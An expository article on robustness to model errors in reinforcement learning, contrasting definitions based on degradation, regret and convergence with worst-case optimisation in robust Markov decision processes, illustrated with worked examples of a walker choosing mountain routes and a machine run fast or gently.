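# Robustness to small model errors in reinforcement learning, and how it differs from worst-case optimisation

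## Decision processes and errors in their models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Trials on a real machine or a real patient are expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often have the agent learn or plan with a model instead, such as a simulator or a table of probabilities estimated from records. The model rarely matches the agent's real surroundings exactly. Researchers who study robustness ask how well the agent performs despite this mismatch, and how to choose its behaviour to account for it. They use "robust" in several senses, ranging from good performance near the assumed model to the best performance under the worst model in a set. All of these senses build on the Markov decision process.

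### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. MDPs date from the late 1940s and the 1950s, when operations researchers used them for tasks such as keeping a warehouse in stock. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) define an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, the reward r(s, a, s′) for that move, and the probability of starting in each state.

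The transition kernel P gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. If a robot's motor weakens as it heats up, the assumption holds only if the state includes the motor's temperature.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, at each step. In general it may depend on the whole history of states and actions so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy involves no randomness. The usual measure of a policy π under a kernel P is its discounted return,

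R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the expectation E averages over the random course of events. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the process stops and pays nothing more.

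The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted return from each possible starting state. For an optimal policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation, which holds for every state s:

v(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

with the sum running over the next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward expected from the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. With finitely many states and actions the equation has exactly one solution, and a policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal from every start. A stationary deterministic policy is therefore always good enough when the kernel is known. To find the solution, a computer can begin with any guess for v, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, a method known as value iteration.

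Grand-Clément illustrates this with a process that has a starting state, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. From the start, one action leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state otherwise; the other action reverses these probabilities. Both states lead back to the start. A policy that takes the first action with probability x has the value γ[xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)]/(1 − γ²) at the start. This is largest at x = 1 if p is above one half and at x = 0 if p is below it. A designer who believes p is 0.51 when it is 0.49 will choose the wrong action every time, although the two actions are worth nearly the same.

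### The nominal model and the true model

The nominal model is the one the designer assumes or estimates, and the true model is the one in which the policy acts. A nominal policy is one that is optimal for the nominal model. The return that the designer computes for this policy using the nominal kernel is easily confused with the return that the policy earns under the true kernel. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, write the next state as a function F of the current state, the action and a random disturbance. The designer may have the wrong F, the wrong distribution for the disturbance, or both. A drone model, for instance, might have the wrong mass in F and a disturbance distribution that understates the gusts.

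Some of this error comes from finite data. The natural estimate of a transition probability is the share of past cases in which the transition occurred. Suppose a mountain club has recorded 100 crossings of an icy slope, 5 of them with a slip. The estimated chance of slipping is 0.05, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.11. With 10,000 crossings and 500 slips, the interval would shrink to about 0.046 to 0.054. An MDP with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 transition distributions to estimate, one for each pair of state and action, and the records usually contain few cases for actions that people seldom try. Grand-Clément therefore suggests allowing a margin around each estimated probability that depends on how often the transition could have been observed. He also points out that, even with a good estimate, it is unclear in advance whether a policy that does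 well for the estimated kernel also does well for kernels close to it, because the return depends on the kernel in a complicated way, through products of probabilities along whole sequences of steps.

Simulators introduce errors that more data of the same kind would not remove. Roboticists call the mismatch between simulation and reality the "reality gap" or "sim-to-real gap". *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) defines the dynamics part of this gap as the discrepancy between the simulator's transition model and the real system's, and traces it to choices programmers make when they build the simulator. They omit some effects, approximate physical contact because it is hard to model accurately, and advance the equations of motion in discrete time steps with a numerical method that adds its own error. *Physical AI* (2026) lists signs of wrong dynamics that engineers can look for on the real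 robot, including overshoot, jamming and unexpected slip. The recommended check is to replay the same sequence of commands in the simulator and on the hardware and compare the responses. According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, even slight deviations in mass or friction can make the difference between success and failure.

A model that was once accurate can also go out of date. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, includes changes in wind and friction, accidental malfunctions and human intervention among the causes. Its software can, for example, alter a simulated robot's torso length from 0.3 to 0.5 or change the workspace around it, either at every step or only between episodes. This timing matters for the mathematics. An agent could learn about a wrong but constant kernel from its own experience,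 whereas earlier experience may mislead it if the kernel keeps changing.

### What can differ from the model

Transitions are one of several places where the real problem can depart from the nominal one. Gu and colleagues arrange the possibilities along the loop between agent and environment:

- The environment itself may have a different transition kernel or a different reward function.
- Sensor noise or delay may give the agent a false reading of the state, so that its policy responds to a state it is not in.
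- The reward signal that reaches the agent during learning may differ from the real reward.
- A fault in a motor, or imprecise execution, may turn the chosen action into another one.

*RobustRLlib* (2026), a more recent software library, likewise separates shifts in actions, in dynamics and in rewards or costs.

Errors in actions are, in effect, errors in transitions. For example, *MAVRL* (2026), a paper on learning reward functions from human feedback, uses grid worlds with cliffs and traps, and raises the probability ε that a random other action replaces the chosen one from 0 to 0.8. When the agent chooses action a, the distribution of its next state is (1 − ε) times the original distribution for a, plus ε times the average distribution for the other actions. With five actions and ε = 0.8, each action is executed with probability 0.2 whatever the agent chooses, so its choices have no effect.

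False observations have a similar effect for a given policy, since the agent takes an action meant for another state and ends up somewhere unexpected. The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* finds that all the approaches it covers vary the transition probabilities, either directly or through forces, actions or observations.

Errors in rewards are simpler to analyse than errors in transition probabilities. Once the policy and the transition kernel are fixed, the return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so an error in one reward changes the return in proportion. An error in a transition probability changes which states the agent visits afterwards, and therefore every later term of the sum. From here on, we therefore focus mainly on transition errors and treat the rewards as known.

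### Distances between models

We need a way to measure a model error before we can call it small. Three measures are common in this field, and each compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. In the earlier slope example, the chance of a slip is 0.05 in the nominal model and 0.10 in the true model.

**Total variation distance** is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. For the slope it is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no possible outcome. For countably many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, also interpret it as the smallest probability that two random outcomes, one from each distribution, differ when we can choose how they depend on each other.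 This interpretation helps with sequences of steps. A programmer could simulate the nominal and true slopes using the same random numbers, and the two would differ in only 5% of crossings.

Some authors, including Kara and Yüksel, double this quantity, so on their scale the distance for the slope is 0.10 and the maximum is 2. A reader comparing bounds from different papers has to check for this factor of 2 first. Total variation here always means the version that ranges from 0 to 1.

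**Kullback-Leibler divergence**, or relative entropy, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]. Taking the true slope as P and the nominal one as Q gives 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.95), or about 0.021. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.017, so the divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance in the strict sense. It also violates the triangle inequality and has no upper limit. If the nominal model gave a slip probability zero and slips happened with probability 0.05, the divergence of the true model from the nominal one would be infinite, while the total variation distance would be 0.05. A set of models defined by a limit on this divergence therefore excludes every model that contains an event the designer thought impossible.

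**Wasserstein distance** also accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If a walker who slips lands 2 metres below one who does not, the Wasserstein distance for the slope is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 metres. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) notes that Wasserstein and total variation distance are equal when all distinct outcomes are one unit apart.

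Whether an error counts as small can depend on the measure used. Suppose a cart always stops at 1.000 metres in the model and always at 1.001 metres in reality. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is only one millimetre. Kara and Yüksel make the same observation about deterministic systems in general and conclude that total variation is too strict a criterion for them. Total variation is much better suited to problems with a few separate outcomes.

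An MDP has one distribution for each state and action, so the distance between two models must be defined across all of them. Below, it is the largest distance between the two models' distributions for any state and action.

### An example with three routes

A walker has to cross a mountain and chooses once among a ledge, a path and a road. The walker slips with the same probability q on the ledge and the path, because the ice is the same, and never slips on the road. The ledge is quick and gives a reward of 10, or −30 after a slip. The path gives 8, or −2 after a slip. The road always gives 6.

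| Route | Reward without a slip | Reward after a slip | Value | Value at q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 10 | −30 | 10 − 40q | 8 |
| Path | 8 | −2 | 8 − 10q | 7.5 |
| Road | 6 | no slip possible | 6 | 6 |

This is an MDP with one decision. The ledge's value, for example, is 10(1 − q) − 30q. The reward comes at the first step, so the discount factor has no effect. The Bellman equation reduces to picking the largest entry in a column.

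The rewards in the table depend on whether the walker slips. When the kernel is known, one can replace them with their averages, here 8, 7.5 and 6, without changing which policy is optimal. Grand-Clément warns that this shortcut fails in general once the kernel is uncertain. In the example it would hide the effect of any error in q, because the averages are computed with q = 0.05 and would stay the same however slippery the mountain turned out to be.

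Models of the mountain differ only in q, so the total variation distance between two of them is the difference between their values of q. In the nominal model q is 0.05, and if the true chance is 0.08, the true model is at a distance of 0.03. The ledge has the highest value in the nominal model, so taking the ledge is the nominal policy. The walker knows that 0.05 is an estimate and that the true chance may be somewhat lower or higher. Which of the three routes is robust?

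## Robustness as good performance near the assumed model

One way to answer is to calculate how the value of each route changes as q moves away from 0.05. The calculation is the same whether the walker chose the route by solving the Bellman equation, following a guidebook or tossing a coin. Researchers who use "robust" in this way are describing the policy, which can be more or less robust, and not the procedure that produced it.

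Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, take this position explicitly. Their analysis applies to any policy, including rules of thumb, policies computed as if the agent could see the whole state, and policies that already come from a robust design method. They study errors in the sensor model rather than in the transition kernel, but their reasons apply to both. A designer often has no reliable figure for the size of the model error, so cannot say in advance which models to guard against. Engineers also write some policies by hand or compute them from a simplified model, and want to know afterwards how much error those policies tolerate. For example, the designers of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, computed its policy with an approximate sensor model, so the policy must be checked against a range of realistic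 sensor models before deployment.

### Two uses of the word

Surveys of the field disagree about what "robust" means. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* defines robustness as "the ability to cope with variations or uncertainty of one's environment". By this definition a policy is robust if it copes, however an engineer found it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write instead that robust reinforcement learning aims to improve worst-case performance. Their formal version is an optimisation problem,

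max over π of the minimum over U of J(π, U),

where J is the expected return and U is whatever is uncertain: the state, the action, the reward or the transition kernel. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, apply the word to policies in the same spirit. For them a robust policy is one that "maximizes the reward while considering a bad, or even adversarial, model". On this usage, a policy is robust because it solves a particular optimisation problem.

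Both usages often occur in the same work. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives a broad definition, then sorts the field's methods into four groups, in each of which an adversary controls some part of the problem during training. Tessler and colleagues begin with a robot that turns out slightly lighter or heavier than in training, which is a concern about performance near the model. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) motivates its worst-case problem with a nominal policy that does badly in a slightly changed environment. Both of these papers start from small errors and propose worst-case optimisation as the remedy. It may well work, but the concern about small errors does not show that it is the only remedy.

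Terminology can also presuppose that a nominal policy is sensitive to model errors. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) calls the nominal policy "the non-robust policy". Its theorem shows that, over a set of two models, this policy's worst-case return is lower than that of the worst-case-optimal policy by a gap of order 1/(1 − γ), the largest order possible when every reward lies between −1 and 1. This shows that a nominal policy can be very sensitive to the model, but one must evaluate a given nominal policy to find out whether it is.

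### Small degradation

Write P₀ for the nominal kernel and d(P, P₀) for the total variation distance between it and another kernel P. The simplest definition limits the policy's degradation. A policy π is robust, with tolerance ε and radius δ, if

R(π, P) ≥ R(π, P₀) − ε for every P with d(P, P₀) ≤ δ.

The tolerance is in units of reward and the radius is a probability. A policy therefore has a curve of tolerances, one for each radius, and calling it "robust" without giving numbers conveys little. The definition limits only losses, so a policy that does better in the true model than in the nominal one still satisfies it.

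*Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) uses a definition of this form, with the probability of success in place of the return. In one example, a robot has to pick up a package at a warehouse entrance and reach a shelf within a fixed time, without entering hazards such as an open stairwell. Once the robot's policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no actions. The policy is robust if no permitted change to the chain lowers the probability of success by more than a given amount.

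Oakley and colleagues also show that the permitted changes need careful description. Some changes only alter the probabilities of transitions already in the model, as when a second robot blocks the way more often than expected. Others add transitions that the model lacked, as when someone removes a shelf and the robot can now reach a hazard. A limit on total variation distance allows both kinds of change, provided they are small. A designer who varies only the nonzero entries of the transition table will miss the second kind.

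In the mountain example, let δ be 0.05, so q runs from 0 to 0.1. The table gives each route's value at the two ends and in the middle, together with its largest degradation and largest regret over the whole range.

| Route | Value at q = 0 | Value at q = 0.05 | Value at q = 0.1 | Largest degradation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Path | 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 2 |
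| Road | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

By the degradation definition, the road is the most robust route because its value never changes. But a walker who chooses it for this reason gets a route worth 6, although the path is worth at least 7 everywhere in this range. Staying at home for a reward of 0 would be just as robust by this definition.

A policy can therefore be insensitive to model errors and still perform poorly, so a small drop in return is informative only alongside the return it is measured from. One solution is to report both numbers. Another, used by Kraske and colleagues, is to require the return to stay above a fixed level in every nearby model. A designer can then also ask how large the model error can become before the return falls below that level.

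### Small regret

Regret compares the policy with the best policy for the same model instead of with its own nominal return. Let R*(P) be the highest return that any policy earns under P. The policy π is robust in this sense if

R*(P) − R(π, P) ≤ ε for every P with d(P, P₀) ≤ δ.

In the example, the ledge is the best route when q is below 1/15 (about 0.067), and the path is best from there up to 0.1. The ledge's regret is largest at q = 0.1, where the ledge is worth 6 and the path 7. The regret of the path and the road is largest at q = 0, where the ledge is worth 10. By this definition, the ledge is the most robust of the three routes and the road the least, which is the reverse of their ranking by degradation.

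A short calculation explains the reversal. Adding and subtracting the nominal returns gives

R*(P) − R(π, P) = [R*(P₀) − R(π, P₀)] + [R(π, P₀) − R(π, P)] + [R*(P) − R*(P₀)].

A policy's regret in the true model is the sum of its regret in the nominal model, its degradation, and the change in the best available return. For the ledge at q = 0.1, these terms are 0, 2 and −1. The ledge loses 2, but half of that loss was unavoidable because the best available return also falls by 1. For the road at q = 0, the terms are 2, 0 and 2. The road was already 2 below the best route in the nominal model, and the better conditions raise the best available return by another 2 without raising the road's return.

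So a policy can lose a lot of value and still have little regret. If a storm took 5 off the value of every route, every degradation would rise by 5 and no regret would change. A policy can also have large regret without losing any value. The path's regret is greatest at q = 0, where its value is highest.

Degradation is useful to someone who has promised the nominal return to a client, or has budgeted for it, because it measures how far the real return can fall below that figure. Regret is useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a better model, because it is the most that exact knowledge of the model could add to the return. Regret takes more work to compute. Finding the degradation in a given model only requires evaluating one policy, while finding the regret also requires solving that model for its optimal policy. Researchers also use the largest regret as a criterion for choosing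 a policy, but as a definition of robustness it applies equally to a policy chosen on other grounds.

### Approaching the optimum as the model improves

Kara and Yüksel define robustness through a limit. Suppose that a designer's models P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on converge to the true model P, perhaps because the designer keeps collecting data. Let πₙ be an optimal policy for Pₙ. Robustness to incorrect models then means that

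R(πₙ, P) → R*(P) as n → ∞.

Policies that are optimal for the assumed models come arbitrarily close to the best possible return in the true model. Kara and Yüksel minimise costs instead of maximising returns, which changes only the signs.

This limit keeps the true model fixed and varies the assumed one, the reverse of the definitions by degradation and by regret. It describes a decision problem and a method of designing policies for it, optimising for the assumed model, rather than one particular policy. The road does not affect the limit, because nobody who optimises for a q near 0.05 would choose the road.

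On a mountain where q is really 0.07, the path is best, at 7.3. A designer who assumes 0.06 picks the ledge, worth 7.2, and has a regret of 0.1. If the assumed value is above 0.067, the designer picks the path and the regret is zero. The regret from the wrong choice is small here because the two routes are worth nearly the same where the choice switches. A limit alone doesn't provide such figures, because it guarantees that some degree of accuracy is good enough without specifying which. A designer with one model and a known error therefore needs a bound as well.

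Kara and Yüksel distinguish robustness from continuity of the optimal cost. In terms of returns, continuity means that R*(Pₙ) → R*(P). It concerns the return the designer computes for the best policy, whereas robustness concerns the return the designer's policy gets in the true model. Either property can hold without the other.

One of Kara and Yüksel's examples shows that the computed cost can be badly wrong while the policy is right. A controller has to guess the position of an object it cannot see, and its cost at each step is the squared error of its guess. The object starts at 1. In the true model, it then jumps at random to 1 or −1 at every step. In the n-th assumed model, it first jumps to 1 − 1/n or −1 + 1/n, then moves to 0 and stays there. As n grows, the assumed models converge to the true one, in the sense that the predicted next positions approach the true ones. With a discount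 factor of 0.9, the designer's computed cost approaches 0.9, while the true optimal cost is 9. The example is meant to show this failure of continuity, but the best policy in both models is to guess 1 at the start and 0 from then on, so using the wrong model does not make the designer's policy any worse.

In an example of the opposite case, a cart can stay in the middle of a table for a reward of 1 or drive towards the edge. In the n-th assumed model, a cart that drives towards the edge stops 1/n millimetres short of it and earns 1 + 1/n. In reality it falls off and earns nothing. The computed optimum of 1 + 1/n converges to the true optimum of 1, yet the policy computed from every assumed model drives the real cart off the table. The example depends on a reward that jumps at the edge and on measuring the distance between models by the cart's position. In total variation, the assumed models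 never get closer to the true one. Kara and Yüksel prove that robustness in this sense holds under some such conditions and fails under others.

### Definitions that allow a larger loss with small probability

A bad outcome may be rare, and some definitions tolerate it for that reason. They differ in what the probability refers to.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) defines a policy as (ξ, δ, ε)-robust if its return exceeds ξ with probability at least 1 − δ in every perturbed model whose distribution over trajectories has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most ε from the nominal one. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results when the agent follows its policy, and the probability refers to chance events within it. The symbols have new meanings here: ξ is the return to be exceeded, δ is the permitted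 probability of failure and ε is the largest model error considered.

We can apply this to the mountain by setting ε to about 0.021, the divergence of a slip probability of 0.10 from one of 0.05. In every model this close, the ledge returns 10 with probability at least 0.9, so the ledge is robust for ξ = 9 and δ = 0.1. The path and the road never return as much as 9, so they fail at any δ below 1. If the walker instead requires a return above 5 with probability 0.95, the road passes and the other two fail, because the probability of slipping on either can be 0.10. The definition therefore measures how reliably a single run reaches the required return, whereas degradation and regret compare averages.

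The divergence here covers whole trajectories, so small errors accumulate. Over 50 independent crossings by the ledge, the divergence grows to about 1, although the error in each crossing is unchanged. A fixed ε therefore allows a much smaller error per step in a long task than in a short one.

Noorani and colleagues point out that in general one cannot find useful values of the three parameters. They do derive some for policies that maximise an exponential criterion,

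J = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where R is the return on one trajectory and the expectation is taken in the nominal model. A negative β gives low returns extra weight. If no return exceeds R_max, the probability of a return of ξ or less in a perturbed model is at most

(R_max − J + ε/|β|)/(R_max − ξ).

The proof first shows that the average return in the perturbed model is at least J − ε/|β|. Because no return can exceed R_max, an average that high limits the chance of low returns. Neither step assumes that the policy is optimal, so the bound holds for any policy with its own value of J, and maximising J makes the bound as tight as possible. The bound can still be loose. For the ledge with β = −0.01, J is about 7.6 and the bound on the chance of a return of 0 or less is about 0.45, while the actual chance is at most 0.10.

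Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, assign probabilities to perturbations of the policy, while the environment stays the same. They study agents built on large language models. Operators often shrink a trained model to save computing costs, by removing parts of the network (pruning) or storing its numbers with less precision (quantization), so the policy in use differs from the trained one. On WebShop, a simulated shopping website, removing 20% of the channels in the network's feed-forward layers nearly destroyed an agent's performance.

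Wang and colleagues compare the return of each perturbed policy with the average return over all perturbations up to size δ. A policy is uniformly robust if no such perturbation brings its return more than ε below this average. It is probabilistically robust if the probability that a random perturbation causes a drop that large is at most β. Wang and colleagues consider the uniform version too restrictive in practice and aim for the probabilistic one.

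The same idea works for errors in the model. If every q between 0 and 0.1 is equally likely, the ledge's degradation can reach 2, but it exceeds 1.8 only when q is above 0.095, which has probability 0.05. The choice of benchmark matters more. If the ice can only be worse than assumed, with every q from 0.05 to 0.1 equally likely, the ledge has an average value of 7 and a lowest value of 6. It therefore falls at most 1 below its average, although it can fall 2 below its value in the nominal model. An agent whose return dropped from 8 to 2 under every perturbation would count as perfectly robust by both of Wang and colleagues' definitions, because its return would never fall below its average. These definitions measure how much the results vary, so one has to check separately that the average is good.

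### Is "every nearby model" a worst case?

A policy's degradation is at most ε in every model within δ of the assumed model exactly when it is at most ε in the worst of those models. The same is true of regret. One could therefore object that the property view is the same as worst-case optimisation.

Evaluating a policy differs from choosing one. Evaluating a policy π means computing the minimum of R(π, P) over the nearby models, whereas worst-case optimisation searches all policies for the one with the highest minimum. The literature on worst-case methods makes the same distinction. Tessler and colleagues define the value of a given policy against the worst adversary, then define the optimal robust policy as the one that maximises this value. Kraske and colleagues describe their analysis of a fixed policy as complementary to methods that search for a robust one.

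Worst-case optimisation and a limit on degradation can lead the walker to different routes. Over the range from 0 to 0.1, the lowest values of the ledge, the path and the road are 6, 7 and 6, so worst-case optimisation selects the path. A walker who can accept a degradation of 2 may take any of the three routes, and can choose between them on other grounds. Choosing the highest nominal value leads to the ledge, which is better than the path for every q below 0.067. If the mountain club digs a tunnel that is always worth 7.5, the path is no longer worst-case optimal, but its degradation is still 0.5, because degradation does not depend on the other routes. Regret does depend on them, and the tunnel raises the ledge's largest regret from 1 to 1.5.

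The reply thus shows that a policy can be robust without being worst-case optimal, and that the nominal policy may qualify. The property view still relies on worst-case reasoning, because the evaluator has to find the worst nearby model, which can be hard. The algorithm by Kraske and colleagues may take time exponential in the size of the problem when the sensor error stays constant over time, although polynomial time is enough when the error may change with the agent's history. The evaluator also gives a model at the edge of the range, however unlikely, as much weight as one next to the nominal model. This matters little for the ledge when the radius is small, since its largest degradation is 40δ, but a large radius can make a policy fail because of a model that nobody believes.

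The reply is weakest when the requirement is a fixed minimum return. If the walker requires an expected reward of at least 6.5 at every q up to 0.1, only the path qualifies, and the path is the worst-case-optimal route. In general, if any policy meets a required minimum return throughout a set of models, the policy with the highest minimum return over that set meets it too. The designer can therefore find out whether an acceptable policy exists by solving the worst-case problem, even without intending to use its solution.

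## Worst-case optimisation over a set of models

A designer who requires a minimum return throughout a range of models needs a way to find the policy with the highest minimum. Let 𝒫 be the set of transition kernels the designer wants protection against, known as the uncertainty set. A robust MDP is the problem

max over π of the minimum over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P),

and a policy that solves it is worst-case-optimal. Grand-Clément proves that with finitely many states and actions such a policy always exists, though it may have to depend on the whole history of states and actions.

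The statistician Abraham Wald used this rule in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He judged a decision procedure by its worst expected loss over all possible states of the world, and looked for procedures that minimise it. Jay Satia and Roy Lave applied the idea to MDPs in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973). Two 2005 papers, Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently showed that a slightly modified Bellman equation solves the problem for a broad class of sets of models. Most later work on robust MDPs builds on these two papers.

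### A return guaranteed across the set

If the true kernel lies in 𝒫, the policy's expected return is at least its worst-case return over 𝒫. The designer doesn't need to say how likely each kernel is, because no average of returns over 𝒫 is below the lowest of them. The bound applies to the expected return and not to a single run, so a walker on a path with a guaranteed expected return of 7 may still slip and get −2.

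The set can be built from data. If a statistical procedure produces a set that contains the true kernel with probability 0.95, then with at least that probability the policy's true expected return is no lower than its worst-case return over the set. The mountain club's 100 crossings gave an interval of about 0.02 to 0.11 for the chance of a slip. At 0.11, the expected reward is 5.6 for the ledge, 6.9 for the path and 6 for the road, so the club would recommend the path and could promise an expected reward of at least 6.9 with 95% confidence. With 10,000 crossings, the interval ends near 0.054. The expected reward is then at least 7.84 for the ledge and at least 7.46 for the path, so the club would recommend the ledge instead and could promise almost 1 more.

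A larger model needs wider intervals, because they must all contain the true values at once. With 10,000 transition distributions and a separate 95% interval for each, about 500 would miss.

We can also vary the size of the set by letting q lie anywhere within r of the nominal 0.05. No route improves as q rises, so the worst case for each is q = 0.05 + r. The ledge is then worth 8 − 40r, the path 7.5 − 10r and the road 6.

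| Radius r | Worst case, ledge | Worst case, path | Worst case, road | Worst-case-optimal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 | Ledge |
| 0.01 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 6 | Ledge |
| 0.05 | 6 | 7 | 6 | Path |
| 0.20 | 0 | 5.5 | 6 | Road |

The ledge is worst-case-optimal for radii below 1/60 (about 0.017), the path for radii between 1/60 and 0.15, and the road for radii above 0.15. Below 1/60, the worst-case-optimal route is therefore also the nominal one.

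At each radius r, the chosen route is the best route for the model with q = 0.05 + r, so worst-case optimisation here amounts to planning with a pessimistic model. The worst model is easy to identify in this example because more ice never helps. In general, the worst model depends on the policy. An east wind slows a drone that flies east and speeds up one that flies west, so the designer has to find the policy and its worst model together.

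### The robust Bellman equation

For many sets, the designer can do this one state at a time. Let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions that the designer allows for state s and action a. The robust Bellman equation is

v(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

It differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in the minimum, which replaces the nominal distribution with the least favourable one in the set.

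For example, an action might lead to an outcome worth 10 with nominal probability 0.8 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.2, so its nominal expectation is 8. If the total variation radius is 0.1, the least favourable distribution moves 0.1 of probability from the good outcome to the bad one. The probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, and the expectation falls to 7.

The same method works with more outcomes. One takes probability from the highest-valued outcomes first, until the total taken equals the radius, and adds it all to the lowest-valued outcome. Suppose values of 10, 6 and 0 have probabilities 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20, for an expectation of 5. With a radius of 0.1, the outcome worth 10 loses all of its 0.05, and the outcome worth 6 loses the other 0.05. The new probabilities are 0, 0.70 and 0.30, and the expectation is 4.2.

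Robust value iteration repeats this calculation for the whole MDP:

1. Start with a guess for v, such as 0 in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the least favourable distribution given the current v, and compute the expected reward plus discounted value under it.
3. Replace v(s) with the largest of these results over the actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until v hardly changes, then choose in each state an action that gives the largest result.

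*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* notes that the inner minimum cannot change by more than the largest change in v, so the method converges for the same reason as ordinary value iteration.

A machine's owner can run it fast or gently. Running it fast earns 1 per step, and the nominal probability that the machine still works at the next step is 0.8. Running it gently earns 0.7 per step and raises that probability to 0.9. A broken machine earns nothing and stays broken. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the nominal value of always running the machine gently is 0.7/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 3.68, against 3.57 for always running it fast, so the nominal policy is to run it gently.

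With a total variation radius of 0.1 for each action, the least favourable probabilities of survival are 0.7 for fast running and 0.8 for gentle running. Starting from 0, robust value iteration gives a working machine the values 1, 1.63, 2.03 and 2.28 in the first four rounds, and the limit is 2.70. Fast running gives the larger result in every round. Gentle running has a worst-case value of 2.50, so the worst-case-optimal policy is to run the machine fast.

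Worst-case optimisation does not favour the gentler treatment here, because an extra 0.1 chance of a breakdown does more harm to a machine that would otherwise have lasted longer. Its recommendation depends on the set of models, so it can differ from what we would ordinarily call caution.

### Rectangular sets

The robust Bellman equation minimises separately for every state and action. This gives the worst-case return only if the separate minimisers together form a kernel in 𝒫. A set that contains every such combination is called rectangular.

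*Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty set with a small example. An agent has two actions in one state and a single action in another, and each action has one uncertain probability. If each probability can take any value from 0.1 to 0.9 regardless of the others, the set is state-action-rectangular, usually written (s, a)-rectangular. If the second action's probability must be twice the first's, but the other state's probability remains free, the set is only s-rectangular, because the choices are independent between states but not between actions. If the other state's probability must also equal the first action's, the set is non-rectangular.

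An example by Grand-Clément shows what goes wrong in the non-rectangular case. A decision maker starts in state A or state B and acts once. In A, action 1 has an expected reward of 1 − p and action 2 has −1. In B, action 1 has 0 and action 2 has 2p − 1. The unknown p can be anything from 0 to 1 but is the same in both states. Solved one state at a time, the problem has an easy answer, which is to take action 1 in both states, with a guaranteed reward of 0 from either. But suppose a fair coin decides the starting state. Someone who takes action 1 in A and tosses a second coin between the actions in B expects

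½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼,

whatever p is. The state-by-state calculation misses this because it combines p = 1, the worst value for action 1 in A, with p = 0, the worst value for action 2 in B. No single model has both. The example also shows that without rectangularity the best policy can depend on how the process starts.

A general set of models also makes computation harder. Even if the set is convex, just finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Grand-Clément's proof starts with the problem of deciding whether a road network allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. This problem is already known to be NP-hard, and the proof converts it into a question about the worst-case return of a policy.

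*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that a Bellman equation can work for all rewards, including rewards that depend on the next state, only if the set is s-rectangular or (s, a)-rectangular. The argument starts from the fact that the equation contains a different minimisation problem for each state, and one kernel has to solve all of them at once.

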